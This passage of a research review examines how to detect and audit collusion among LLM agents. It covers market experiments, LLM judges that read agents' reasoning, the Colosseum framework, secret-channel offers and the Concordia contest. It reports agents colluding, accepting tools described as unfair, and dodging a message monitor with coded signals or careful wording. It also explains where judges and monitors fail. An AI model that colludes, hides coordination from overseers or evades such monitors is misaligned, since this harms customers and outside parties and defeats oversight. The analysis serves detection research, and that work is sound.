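The first pilot used the duopoly and the P1 instructions of Fish and colleagues. Five markets ran for 30 periods. Collusion counted as formed in the second period in which both prices lay between about 1.70 (halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price) and 2.31 (20% above the monopoly price). Three markets met this criterion, in periods 13, 21 and 23, while the other two stayed above the monopoly price. Cahyono continued the three markets for ten more periods under each of three conditions, giving 30 periods per condition. Both prices stayed in the band in all 30 periods when both sellers were kept, in 9 when one was replaced, and in 1 when both were replaced.

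Replacing a seller made buyers worse off, because fresh sellers opened near the price ceiling and prices left the band upwards. Reading these numbers alone as evidence that replacement breaks up collusion would therefore be misleading. The profit gain index would have been just as misleading, since two sellers who both charge 2.50 score −0.55, as if they were in a price war. The ten-period continuations were also too short to give a fresh pair much chance of meeting the criterion, which no original pair had met before period 13.

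The second pilot used the double auction of Agrawal and colleagues, in which five buyers and five sellers all name prices. The sellers could chat, and a message from a chief executive pressured them to keep their margins high. After 20 rounds, Cahyono continued each of five sessions in four ways: with the pressure kept, with it removed silently, with its removal announced, and with the pressure removed and the sellers' memory and chat wiped. Only one session was trading clearly above the supposed competitive price of $90, at $97.13, so there was little collusion to remove. In every continuation, the price stayed exactly the same for all ten rounds. Even sellers without a memory kept to it, because they could read the public record of trades.

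In this auction, a price of $97 can last indefinitely without any coordination. Every seller has one lot per round and every buyer wants one. A lot is worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so all five lots can sell at any price in between. A seller who undercuts the others earns less and gains no customers, so nothing pushes prices back to $90, which is only the midpoint of the range.

Both pilots failed because they could not distinguish sellers who were maintaining a collusive arrangement from sellers who kept a price because they had no reason to change it. The fresh sellers were meant to show competitive pricing, but in the duopoly they started with even higher prices, and in the auction they copied the existing price. The evidence that collusion persists therefore comes from a single game in which the agents do not compete.

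### Checking the default beforehand

The joint-task game could test persistence because fresh agents of all three models reject when there is no reward. Any test of persistence needs fresh agents that default to not colluding. If fresh agents would also keep prices high, high prices after an intervention may not be caused by earlier collusion.

Before creating any histories, an experimenter can check whether agents collude by default by having fresh agents play under the conditions that will hold after the intervention, for as many rounds as the continuations will last. If none of 15 pairs colludes, the 95% Wilson interval for the collusion rate still extends to 20%, while with 40 pairs it extends to 9%.

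In a market, fresh sellers must both start at competitive prices and return to them after seeing high prices. To test the second requirement, the experimenter could give fresh sellers an invented record of ten periods at the monopoly price, much as Liu and colleagues inserted invented cooperation, and see whether prices come down. If prices stay high, the price record alone is enough to sustain them. A reset must also clear any public record that fresh agents can read, and the experimenter should report prices that fall to the competitive level separately from prices that rise above the monopoly level.

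Some LLM sellers nearly meet these conditions, such as the summary agents of Bichler and colleagues and Garra's DeepSeek agents with the P2 instructions. Such sellers rarely collude unaided, so the experimenter would have to start the collusion with a temporary measure, such as letting them agree on prices.

Experiments with people already do this. Chowdhury and Crede chose markets with three sellers because earlier studies had found little collusion among three people who could not communicate. Fonseca and Normann also ran groups that could not exchange messages in either part of the experiment, to separate the effect of past communication from that of experience with the market.

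## Auditing what agents say against what they do

The auction in Cahyono's second pilot comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who looked for collusion partly in what the sellers wrote. LLM agents produce a lot of text for auditors to read, and that text can influence behaviour. Fish and colleagues, for example, changed an agent's next price by implanting a sentence in its plan. But an agent may write about coordinating and then not do it, or coordinate without mentioning it, so auditors still need tests such as forced price cuts and new partners.

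### Sellers who can chat

Agrawal and colleagues ran 30-round sessions in which a trade took place when a buyer's bid matched or exceeded a seller's ask. Five sellers each had one lot per round, so a session allowed at most 150 trades. Their competitive price of $90 is only the midpoint between a lot's value to sellers ($80) and to buyers ($100).

Each seller could send one message per round, which the other sellers read in the next round. The instructions did not suggest a use for these messages. After each round, another LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's private reasoning and scored it from 1 (little or no coordination) to 4 (very high). It did not see the messages, because Agrawal and colleagues wanted to know how much intent the reasoning alone would reveal.

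| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chat | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 | 79 |
| Chat | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 | 43 |
| Chat and oversight | $86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | $365 | 58 |
| Chat and pressure | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | $378 | 23 |
| Chat, oversight and pressure | $96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | $450 | 28 |

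The last column divides total profit by the average margin over $80, so it is only approximate.

Sellers who could chat had significantly higher coordination scores, but the market results are less clear. Sellers with chat earned about a quarter less than those without because they sold far fewer lots, though the two groups' intervals overlap for both price and profit. Collusion is supposed to benefit the colluders, so the sellers' reasoning looks more collusive than their results do. Agrawal and colleagues observe that sellers who colluded more often earned less.

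The pressure came from the chief executive, who told the seller in a message that management tracked the average price of its completed trades and would decommission it if its margins were not healthy. Coordination scores were very high from the start, and prices rose to about $96. But a seller given this message has a reason to hold out for a high price whatever the others do, because management judges it by price and not by volume. Agrawal and colleagues mention this possibility, which the prices cannot rule out.

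Under oversight, the sellers knew that another LLM was reading their messages. If that LLM ever gave the highest collusion score, all sellers were limited to five characters per message for the rest of the session. Prices and coordination scores fell. Some sellers still tried to coordinate with an arrow or the word "wait", and one planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". An agent that knows it is being watched may simply write more carefully, so a lower coordination score is weak evidence by itself. The fall in prices is better evidence that oversight had a real effect, though the threat, the monitoring and the shorter messages may each have contributed. When the sellers were also under pressure from the chief executive, oversight made almost no difference to the price.

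### Checking the judge

To validate the judge, Agrawal and colleagues had it score 500 rounds ten times each. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.948. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still be consistently wrong, for example by giving a 4 to every seller who mentioned another seller. Agrawal and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings.

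This gap matters most for the comparison between chat and no chat. The judge doesn't see the messages, but the sellers write about them in their reasoning. One seller, for example, wrote that the messages confirmed "a unified front". Sellers who receive messages have more to write about coordination, which could raise their scores even if they behaved the same as sellers without chat.

*Colosseum*, the framework for auditing groups of LLM agents, compares an LLM judge with human annotators. Three annotators and a GPT-5.4 judge rated 36 transcripts on three scales from 0 to 5. On the simplest scale, for whether collusion occurred, the rank correlation between the judge and the median human rating was 0.67. On the two scales for tampering and manipulation, it was 0.37 and 0.42. The annotators also agreed less with each other on these two scales, so the lower correlations may be partly due to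 the questions. The choice of judge also mattered, since a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, gave lower scores and detected less collusion in the same experiment.

However accurately a judge reads what agents write, it can only recover what they believe or claim. In the pricing experiments of *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), half of the markets with DeepSeek agents ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent undercuts, while the other half settled at prices between 1.6 and 2.2. The agents described both outcomes as tacit collusion, so a judge that relied on these descriptions would have been wrong about the half that ended near the Nash price.

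*Faithful yet Collusive* tests more systematically whether agents describe their own pricing correctly. It uses an LLM to extract causal claims from the reasoning of nine models, such as a claim that the rival's price influences the agent's own, and then uses statistical tests to find which past values helped to predict the prices. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but misdescribed what its prices depended on. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5 described the dependence most accurately and still charged more than the Nash price, so accurate reasoning does not guarantee competitive prices. The statistical tests can also mislead when two sellers hold a constant high price, because there is no variation to predict and the sellers will seem to ignore each other.

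### Dividing two products between two firms

Without messages, an auditor depends mainly on actions. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied market division, in which competitors each take part of the market and leave the rest to the other. They used Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities and the total quantity determines the price. Two copies of the same LLM each ran a firm that could make two products. For each product,

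price = 100 − *Q*/2,

where *Q* is the two firms' combined output. In the main setting, each firm had a unit cost of 40 for one product and 50 for the other, and the firm with the low cost for one product had the high cost for the other.

Lin and colleagues measured market division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, the index is 0.5 if they share a product's sales equally and 1 if one firm has them all. They measured harm to buyers with consumer surplus, which is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid. For one product, this is ½ × (100 − price) × *Q*. They divided it by the consumer surplus in the one-period Nash equilibrium, so a ratio below 1 means buyers are worse off than under competition.

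In a typical run with GPT-4.1, the index was 1 for both products and the consumer surplus ratio was 0.726. No firm re-entered a market it had left, although re-entry would have been profitable in the short run. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood the rival would retaliate. A simpler explanation is that each firm specialised in the product it could make more cheaply. The demand formula shows how much each firm was giving up by staying out.

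| Unit costs of a firm's two products | Profit per firm, Nash | Profit per firm, divided | Extra profit from one round of re-entry | Consumer surplus ratio, divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 and 50 | 1,444 | 1,800 | 200 | 0.67 |
| 49 and 50 | 1,134 | 1,301 | 300 | 0.57 |
| 50 and 50 | 1,111 | 1,250 | 313 | 0.56 |

With costs of 40 and 50, a firm that stays out of its rival's market gives up only 11% of its profit. It could easily miss an opportunity that small, especially if it had stopped experimenting. The lower consumer surplus adds no evidence of coordination, because restricting output is the most profitable choice for a firm that is alone in a market. No firm re-entered, so no firm had an occasion to retaliate. The record would look the same if the firms had never found out what re-entry was worth.

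Simple specialisation is a weaker explanation when costs are nearly equal. Lin and colleagues report a run with costs of 49 and 50 in which GPT-4.1 agents again divided the market, although re-entry would have raised a firm's profit by 23%. An agent could still have been following a rule to make whatever is cheapest, however small the difference. Lin and colleagues also ran markets with equal costs, where that rule favours neither product, and they conclude from both settings that many of the models can divide markets. Even with equal costs, though, a small accidental lead in one product could grow into specialisation. The paper's significance tests compare the 50 rounds of a run with the Nash equilibrium, so they show that the run departed from competition but not how often runs do.

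Forcing a firm back into its rival's market would test directly for retaliation. Quantity competition is unusually well suited to this test. When firms compete on price, punishment and a simple response to a cheaper rival both lead to a price cut, but when they compete on quantity, the two reactions differ. Suppose the experimenter makes one firm produce 20 units of its rival's product. A rival that considers only current profit would cut its own output from 60 to 50 units, while one that retaliates would produce more or enter the first firm's market.

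### Regret when the agents are supposed to cooperate

*Colosseum* tests agents that are supposed to work as a team, so it compares their actions with the cooperative optimum rather than a competitive benchmark. The cooperative optimum is the combination of actions that gives the whole team the highest total reward. The tasks include assigning software tickets, scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospital departments. All have explicit reward formulas, so the highest total can be calculated or found by trying every combination. Regret is the difference between that total and what the team achieved.

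High regret may just mean that the agents performed badly, so the framework also measures which agents lost reward. An agent's individual regret is the additional reward it could have earned by changing only its own action. The coalition advantage is the average individual regret of the agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average inside it. A positive value means that, on average, the outsiders gave up more reward through their own choices than the coalition's members did.

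Suppose four agents, A to D, each choose one of four jobs. Jobs 1 and 2 are each worth 7 to A or B and 10 to C or D. Jobs 3 and 4 are each worth 6 to A or B and 2 to C or D. Each agent receives the job's value to that agent, divided by the number of agents who chose it. The highest possible total is 10 + 10 + 6 + 6 = 32, when C and D take jobs 1 and 2, one each, and A and B do the same with jobs 3 and 4.

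| Private messages between A and B | Jobs of A, B, C and D | Total reward | Team regret | Coalition advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plan to take jobs 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 18 | 14 | 3 |
| The same plan | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing suspicious | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 18 | 14 | 3 |
| The same plan | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 19 | 13 | −1 |

The first row is direct collusion, visible in both messages and actions. In the second row, A and B plan to collude but then choose harmless actions, perhaps because C and D have already claimed the better jobs. *Colosseum* calls this attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper". A judge that read the messages would flag collusion, but the regret would be zero. The third row is hidden collusion, which shows in the actions but not in the messages.

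The example also shows that regret cannot establish whether agents coordinated. A and B each prefer jobs 1 and 2, so the third row would look the same if both had chosen selfishly without coordinating. In the fourth row, A and B choose the same job by mistake. The team loses almost as much as it does when collusion succeeds, but the coalition does worse than the outsiders. In the experiments, agents instructed to collude also sometimes chose the same task and lost reward.

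### How often words and actions disagreed

In its main test, *Colosseum* gave two agents in a team a private channel, without hinting that they should collude, and compared that team with one that had only a public channel. A second version also told the two agents to maximise their joint reward. The test ran each of 19 models on the same ten task set-ups.

| Change from the team with only a public channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
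| --- | --- | --- |
| Coalition advantage rose by any amount | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

These are counts of models, not runs. With the private channel alone, at least nine models gained an advantage without a clear change in what their agents wrote. With the instruction, the two measures gave different results for at most eight models. *Colosseum* concludes that a private channel alone leads to more hidden collusion.

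That conclusion depends on the two thresholds. If the channel had no effect on actions, about half of the models would still show some increase in advantage by chance, and 11 or more out of 19 would do so about a third of the time. The paper's significance tests give nearly the opposite result. Averaged over all models, the judge's score rose by 0.51 points (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71), while the rise in coalition advantage, 0.31, was not distinguishable from zero (−0.52 to 1.19). An appendix therefore describes the behaviour as mainly attempted collusion. This is the safer reading, though half a point on a five-point scale may only reflect the judge's reaction to any private conversation. In one sample message, an agent with the private channel suggested that the two "avoid duplicates and cover more ground", which an agent cooperating legitimately could also write.

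One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did change its actions. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 over 50 task set-ups (0.07 to 4.30), while the judge's score rose by only 0.13. However, the researchers chose this model for the longer test because its first result was high, so the estimate is probably inflated. They also acknowledge that a private channel adds communication as well as secrecy. Two agents who can talk more may coordinate better without meaning to disadvantage anyone. Giving the control team a second public channel would separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

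Reading what agents write can still help prevent collusion. In another test, where agents had instructions to collude, a monitor read the private channel and reported suspicious plans to the whole team. The coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who would do which task, so it would also have reported the colleague who wanted to avoid duplicate work.

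### Offering a collusion tool openly

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let agents decide whether to accept a secret tool. The agents played a bluffing card game and a game about harvesting apples while keeping a shared river clean, each with four players. Before play, an agent was offered either a secret channel or secret strategic hints to share with a partner of its choice. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

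Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The table gives results for the secret channel with five of the larger models, as percentages of all offers.

| Model | Accepted, openly unfair | Alliance formed | Accepted, neutral wording | Accepted, ethical concern raised | Accepted a fair analysis tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
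| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 99 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 23 | 100 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Two models refused the secret channel when it was described as unfair, apparently for different reasons. Qwen2.5-72B accepted a fair tool that was available to everyone, so it distinguished between the offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused the fair tool, so its refusal of the secret channel may have had little to do with unfairness. Both models accepted the secret channel at least some of the time when neutral wording left out the description of it as unfair. Zeng and Rudzicz point out that someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to include that description.

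Accepting a tool is also different from colluding. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 formed few alliances because they often chose Claude as their partner, and Claude refused every invitation. How often an offer leads to collusion therefore depends on which other agents are in the game. When smaller models did form alliances in the card game, their actions matched their messages. About 74% of secret messages contained promises not to challenge the partner's bluffs. The allied players' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score roughly tripled.

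Accepting an offered tool can show that an agent has no firm objection to colluding, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would look for a way to collude. The offer supplies the idea and the means, and to some extent the permission, because it comes from the game's designer. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%. When the instructions no longer told it to maximise its points, its acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. A test of whether agents seek out collusion would have to place the channel among ordinary tools, without an invitation, and record whether agents used it against others.

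The acceptance rates also look more precise than they are. Most are close to 0% or 100% for a given wording, so repeating an offer a hundred times mainly confirms how the model reacts to that wording. Differences between wordings are much more informative, but there were only six.

### Competitive bids that move together

Both kinds of audit can fail if agents coordinate without writing about it and each agent's actions look normal. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility in first-price auctions. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1. The winning bid averages 2/3 if their bids are independent, but only 1/2 if they always bid the same amount. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, so an auditor who checks one bidder at a time cannot tell the two cases apart, however many bids there are. The seller's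 average revenue is lower when the bids match, but noticing this requires knowing what independent bidders would have paid.

Copies of one LLM might coordinate in this way without intending to, because they react alike to the same information. To test this, Xu and colleagues gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three prompts, making 60 agents. The agents bid for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures. The researchers adjusted each bid by removing the part that public information about the order could explain, then calculated the correlation between what remained of two agents' bids. At a temperature of 0.3, with the most thorough adjustment, the correlation was 0.053 between copies of the same model (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) and 0.0001 between different models. With a simpler adjustment that used only two facts about the order, it was 0.110 between copies and 0.023 between different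 models.

Shared models therefore seem to matter, but the effect is small and fragile. A correlation of 0.053 means one copy's unexplained bids account for about 0.3% of the variation in the other's. With the thorough adjustment, the interval excluded zero only at a temperature of 0.3, although the correlation tended to fall as the temperature rose (p = 0.002). Xu and colleagues do not estimate how much revenue a seller would lose, because the estimate would depend heavily on the adjustment. The copies also don't reward or punish each other, so even a larger correlation would not meet the strategy standard for collusion.

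An auditor could compare bidders in pairs and flag those whose bids are too closely correlated. Xu and colleagues tried this on 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain, where specialised firms bid to supply the next block of transactions. Their data covered 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. Many pairs were highly correlated for lawful reasons, most obviously because one operator may bid under several names. Even after Xu and colleagues removed the pairs they could link to a single operator, the correlation threshold would have had to be 0.81 to wrongly flag only 5% of the remaining pairs. Removing pairs that submitted bids at the same time lowered the threshold to 0.50, but this step assumes, without proof, that such pairs share infrastructure.

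More data does not solve this problem. For 55 pairs with a long shared history, using up to 30 times as many rounds made chance correlations much smaller, but the threshold stayed close to 0.9 because the remaining correlations were real. These bidders do not run LLMs, so the results do not measure how well an alarm would work on LLM agents. But in a market with similar background correlations, a value of 0.053 would not stand out.

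Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to detect collusion. On one day of the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. Grouping the bids by operator raised the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, based on how often each bidder led the auction, from 0.066 to 0.228. The same approach could show how many competing sellers depend on one LLM, though the experiment with 60 agents suggests agents that share a model are much less alike than those that share an owner.

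## Cooperation with unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

People who deploy LLM agents often want them to cooperate, including with agents they have never met. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, tested this by hiding the final scenarios and partners from the contestants. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the contest in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. In a mixed-motive scenario, the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

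The contest's design comes from Melting Pot, a 2021 benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error. Melting Pot separates the rules of a game (the substrate) from the other players (the background population), so an experimenter can put an agent into a familiar game with strangers. The Q-learning agents of Eschenbaum and colleagues failed this test. Concordia keeps the separation but replaces video game moves with ordinary English.

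The contest had five scenarios, called substrates: merchants haggle over fruit, friends choose a pub, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Every entry ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants supplied only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and write prompts. The results therefore compare ways of using one small model from 2024 and are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

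### A sale of bruised apples

The haggling scenario is set in a town called Fruitville, where two to four merchants negotiate over several rounds. Each merchant starts with a life history and a personality that the contestant cannot see in advance. In each round, a narrator program called the Game Master describes the situation. The contestant's code turns that description into a prompt, and Gemma writes what the merchant says or tries to do. The Game Master then decides what happens and tells the players. Each merchant's final score depends on the outcome.

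In one run, a merchant called Maeve Parsnipvale was selling bruised apples to another merchant, Linnea. Maeve said she had paid two coins for each apple but would accept one and a half. When Linnea offered one coin, Maeve suggested one and a quarter, and they eventually made a deal. An LLM that summarised the run for Smith and colleagues praised Maeve's patience and cooperative intent.

If Maeve was telling the truth about her costs, she lost at least three quarters of a coin on every apple. She may have preferred that to letting the apples rot, or she may have been bluffing, and we can't tell which from the conversation alone. In another run, the summary described a merchant called Ivy Mossheart as having strong interpersonal skills, even though she failed to agree on a price.

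### New partners, but the same five problems

Each scenario had two modes. In resident mode, most players were copies of the submitted agent and a minority were background agents. This tested whether a cooperative group could withstand a newcomer who might not cooperate. In visitor mode, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the habits of others.

For two months, contestants could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The final agents then faced 14 held-out scenarios with new settings, different numbers of players and new background agents. The background agents in the public scenarios were all inclined to cooperate, but some of the held-out ones were not. The five substrates, which included haggling and strikes, stayed the same, so contestants could tune their agents to them in advance. The contest therefore tested new partners more thoroughly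 than new kinds of problem.

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge may be a sign of overfitting.

### Scores and rankings

Smith and colleagues define the score in two ways. In their formal protocol, it depends on the proportion of players who choose jointly cooperative strategies. In their account of the contest, it is the agent's own return, because they designed the scenarios so that an agent needs to cooperate to do well. The two scores can differ, since a worker who keeps earning wages while colleagues strike may get a good return without contributing to the strike.

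The average entry scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. The average was above 0.5 in several scenarios and close to 0.9 in one.

Smith and colleagues ranked the entries with Elo ratings, a chess system that turns wins and losses in pairwise comparisons into a single number. The rating does not reflect how large each win was. After the held-out scenarios, the five finalists played in a tournament with each other and with a baseline called the rational agent.

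| Entry | Approach | Elo, held-out scenarios | Elo, final tournament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| taehun_cgcal | Seeks common ground while tracking its own profit | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | Infers what the others are like, then reasons about the game | 1577 | 1538 |
| Loss aversion agent | Chooses the action with the smallest expected loss | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | Considers the others' state of mind and avoids risk | 1566 | 1476 |
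| Rational agent | Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | Picks a personality to counter its opponents | 1588 | 1433 |

The baseline came 16th of 26 in the held-out scenarios, and only five entries did significantly better. The leader, MegaMind, had a moderate advantage of 111 Elo points over the baseline, which means it should win about 65% of comparisons between the two.

MegaMind then came last in the final by Elo rating, below the baseline. Three ranking methods based on voting rules agree with Elo on the top three but put MegaMind fourth and the baseline last. MegaMind's fall from first place is therefore more certain than its exact final rank.

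### Which abilities transferred

Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each substrate with the abilities they expected it to require. They later estimated how each label affected scores. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average entry's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that the scenarios test the intended abilities. They also estimate that persuasion was the main ability separating the best entries from the baseline, and that the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

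With only five substrates, it is hard to separate the effect of an ability from the effect of the game that requires it. Every substrate except haggling is labelled as requiring persuasion, so the estimated effect of persuasion largely compares haggling with the other four. Only the reality show is labelled for following conventions, and only the pub scenario for coordination. Entries may have scored badly in these games for reasons unrelated to the labels, such as a theoretical maximum score that no player could realistically reach.

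The logs and the contestants' reports show that agents failed when they lost track of their task, acted selfishly, or said one thing and did another. Contestants also struggled to make their agents infer what others intended. Some of these problems probably come from the small model, which sometimes produced text unrelated to the scenario.

### Skill, agreeableness or a good fit

A high score could mean that an agent is good at cooperating with strangers, or just that it agrees to most things. Accepting every reasonable proposal is a good strategy with cooperative partners, and it should fail only against the less cooperative agents in some of the held-out scenarios. An agent that always agrees would have been a useful second baseline. The closest entry in the rankings is FairAltruisticV2, which came 21st. If its name describes it accurately, generosity alone was not enough to reach the top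 of the rankings.

MegaMind's results suggest another explanation: a good fit with the background agents the organisers wrote. An agent that counters one set of opponents well may do badly against another. But the final included only six agents, so its ranking may also depend on who else qualified.

In resident mode, most of an agent's partners are copies of itself, and two teams tried to exploit this. Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy when it found them, while Secret AIgent tried to detect its own clones and cooperate with them. Sherlock came 23rd and Secret AIgent 20th, both below the baseline. A more successful version of the tactic could raise an agent's resident score without improving its behaviour towards strangers. Publishing separate rankings for the two modes would expose this. Running the background agents on other models, much as pricing researchers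 have mixed rivals, would make the visitor test harder.

### The same skill in a cartel

An agent that can recognise a chance for mutual gain, win the others over and discourage defectors would be valuable both as a colleague and as a member of a cartel, which needs the same abilities. The contest score would not distinguish cooperation from collusion, because it measures only the outcomes for the players being evaluated.

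In the standard pricing market, two sellers who move from the Nash price to the monopoly price raise their combined profit by 0.228 per potential customer. The average potential customer's benefit, which the logit formula gives as μ × ln(A₁ + A₂ + A₀), falls by 0.388, from 0.715 to 0.327. A cooperation score based on the sellers' joint profit would be perfect, even though sellers and customers together are worse off by 0.16 per potential customer.

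A cooperation score should therefore come with a second number, the change in outsiders' welfare compared with when the agents do not coordinate. Keeping the two numbers separate is better than adding them, because not every loss to an outsider is objectionable. In the strike scenario, the workers' cooperation hurts their boss. This is collusion by the definition used for markets, but many people would consider it legitimate.

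Contest organisers could also write scenarios in pairs. In one version, two fruit merchants agree on who supplies which village so that less fruit goes to waste. In the other, they need the same negotiating skills to agree to charge the villagers more. An agent that succeeds in both versions has the skill but shows no concern for outsiders. If it reaches an agreement only in the harmless version, that is some evidence of restraint.

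### Converging without a word

Concordia's agents can talk to each other, so they can negotiate a common plan. Sellers who can't communicate need another way to converge on a price. People often coordinate without talking by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to everybody. For instance, two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options in one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Players told to "pick" can choose any option, while those told to "coordinate" earn points only if they choose the same one as an unknown partner.

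The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players choose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice gives 1 and complete agreement gives 5. If seven of ten players choose Saturday night and three choose Sunday night, the probability of a match is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 0.53, and the score is 2.67.

| Questions and players | Pick | Coordinate | Increase |
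| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Amsterdam, Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.15 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 2.18 | 0.98 |
| Nottingham, Llama models | 2.21 | 2.50 | 0.29 |
| Nottingham, Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.14 | 0.15 |

Most of the agreement between LLMs in Aharon and colleagues' study seems to come from shared habits rather than from an attempt to anticipate a partner. The models matched nearly as often when they had no reason to as when they did. People rarely agreed when picking for themselves and agreed much more often when they tried to match. Aharon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LLMs are remarkably good at coordinating without communication.

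Each row for models covers a single family, and Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinate substantially better than a mixed group because their answers vary less. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly did better than the mixed group when they had to guess or coordinate.

Some of the agreement may come from the order of the options rather than their content. When nothing stood out, models often chose the first item on the list. Aharon and colleagues asked each question in three random orders, 30 times each. If all models saw the same three orders and the score pools all the answers, players who always chose the first of five items would score about 2.3 on average. This habit would not help two agents that received the list in different orders.

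Focal points also depend on labels that mean something to both players. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes focal points from coordination between agents that share no such labels. An evaluator could remove the shared order by shuffling the options separately for each agent, and remove the shared labels by giving each agent its own meaningless names for the options. Any remaining agreement would need another explanation, such as a difference in payoffs.

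Models also differ from people in which answers they pick as the obvious choice. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from the open model GPT-oss-120B with people's answers in the "coordinate" condition, the score was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. Asking the model to think like a resident of the city reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49, but more reasoning did not help.

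### Complementing each other or moving together

Coordinating sometimes requires agents to make different choices. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and don't know how many others there are or what they guessed.

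Suppose the target is 137. If all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, and if all guess 14, it is 140. Agents that react identically will switch between the two guesses forever. They succeed if three stay at 13 while seven move to 14, so they need to take different roles.

To detect such roles, Riedl measures the information that two agents' current guesses provide about what happens next. For example, if a lamp lights only when two switches are in different positions, knowing one position doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is lit, but knowing both lets you work it out. This is synergistic information, which agents that complement each other should produce. If the switches always move together and the lamp follows them, knowing either position is enough, so the information is redundant. Unique information is available from one switch but not the other.

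Sellers who change their prices in step would produce mostly redundant information, as would the correlated bids that auditors look for in auctions. Firms that divide up customers might instead produce synergy. The measure describes how agents coordinate but doesn't identify who is harmed.

The synergy between two sources is

synergy = information from both together − information from the first − information from the second + redundancy.

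The first three quantities come from the data, but the researcher has to choose a definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that several definitions exist, some rest on incompatible principles, and none is best for every purpose. One common choice is the smaller of the two individual amounts.

Defining redundancy as the smaller of the two agents' individual amounts of information can give a positive synergy score even when the agents don't interact. Riedl's pairwise test uses two agents' current positions to predict both of their next positions. Suppose each agent is equally likely to be high or low, ignores the other, and always repeats its own last position. Each agent's position provides one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), and together they provide two. The redundancy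 is then one bit, so the synergy is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit. The definition in Riedl's main analysis gives the same result here. Riedl uses the smaller-amount definition as a cautious check because it tends to overstate redundancy, but in this formula, overstating redundancy also overstates synergy.

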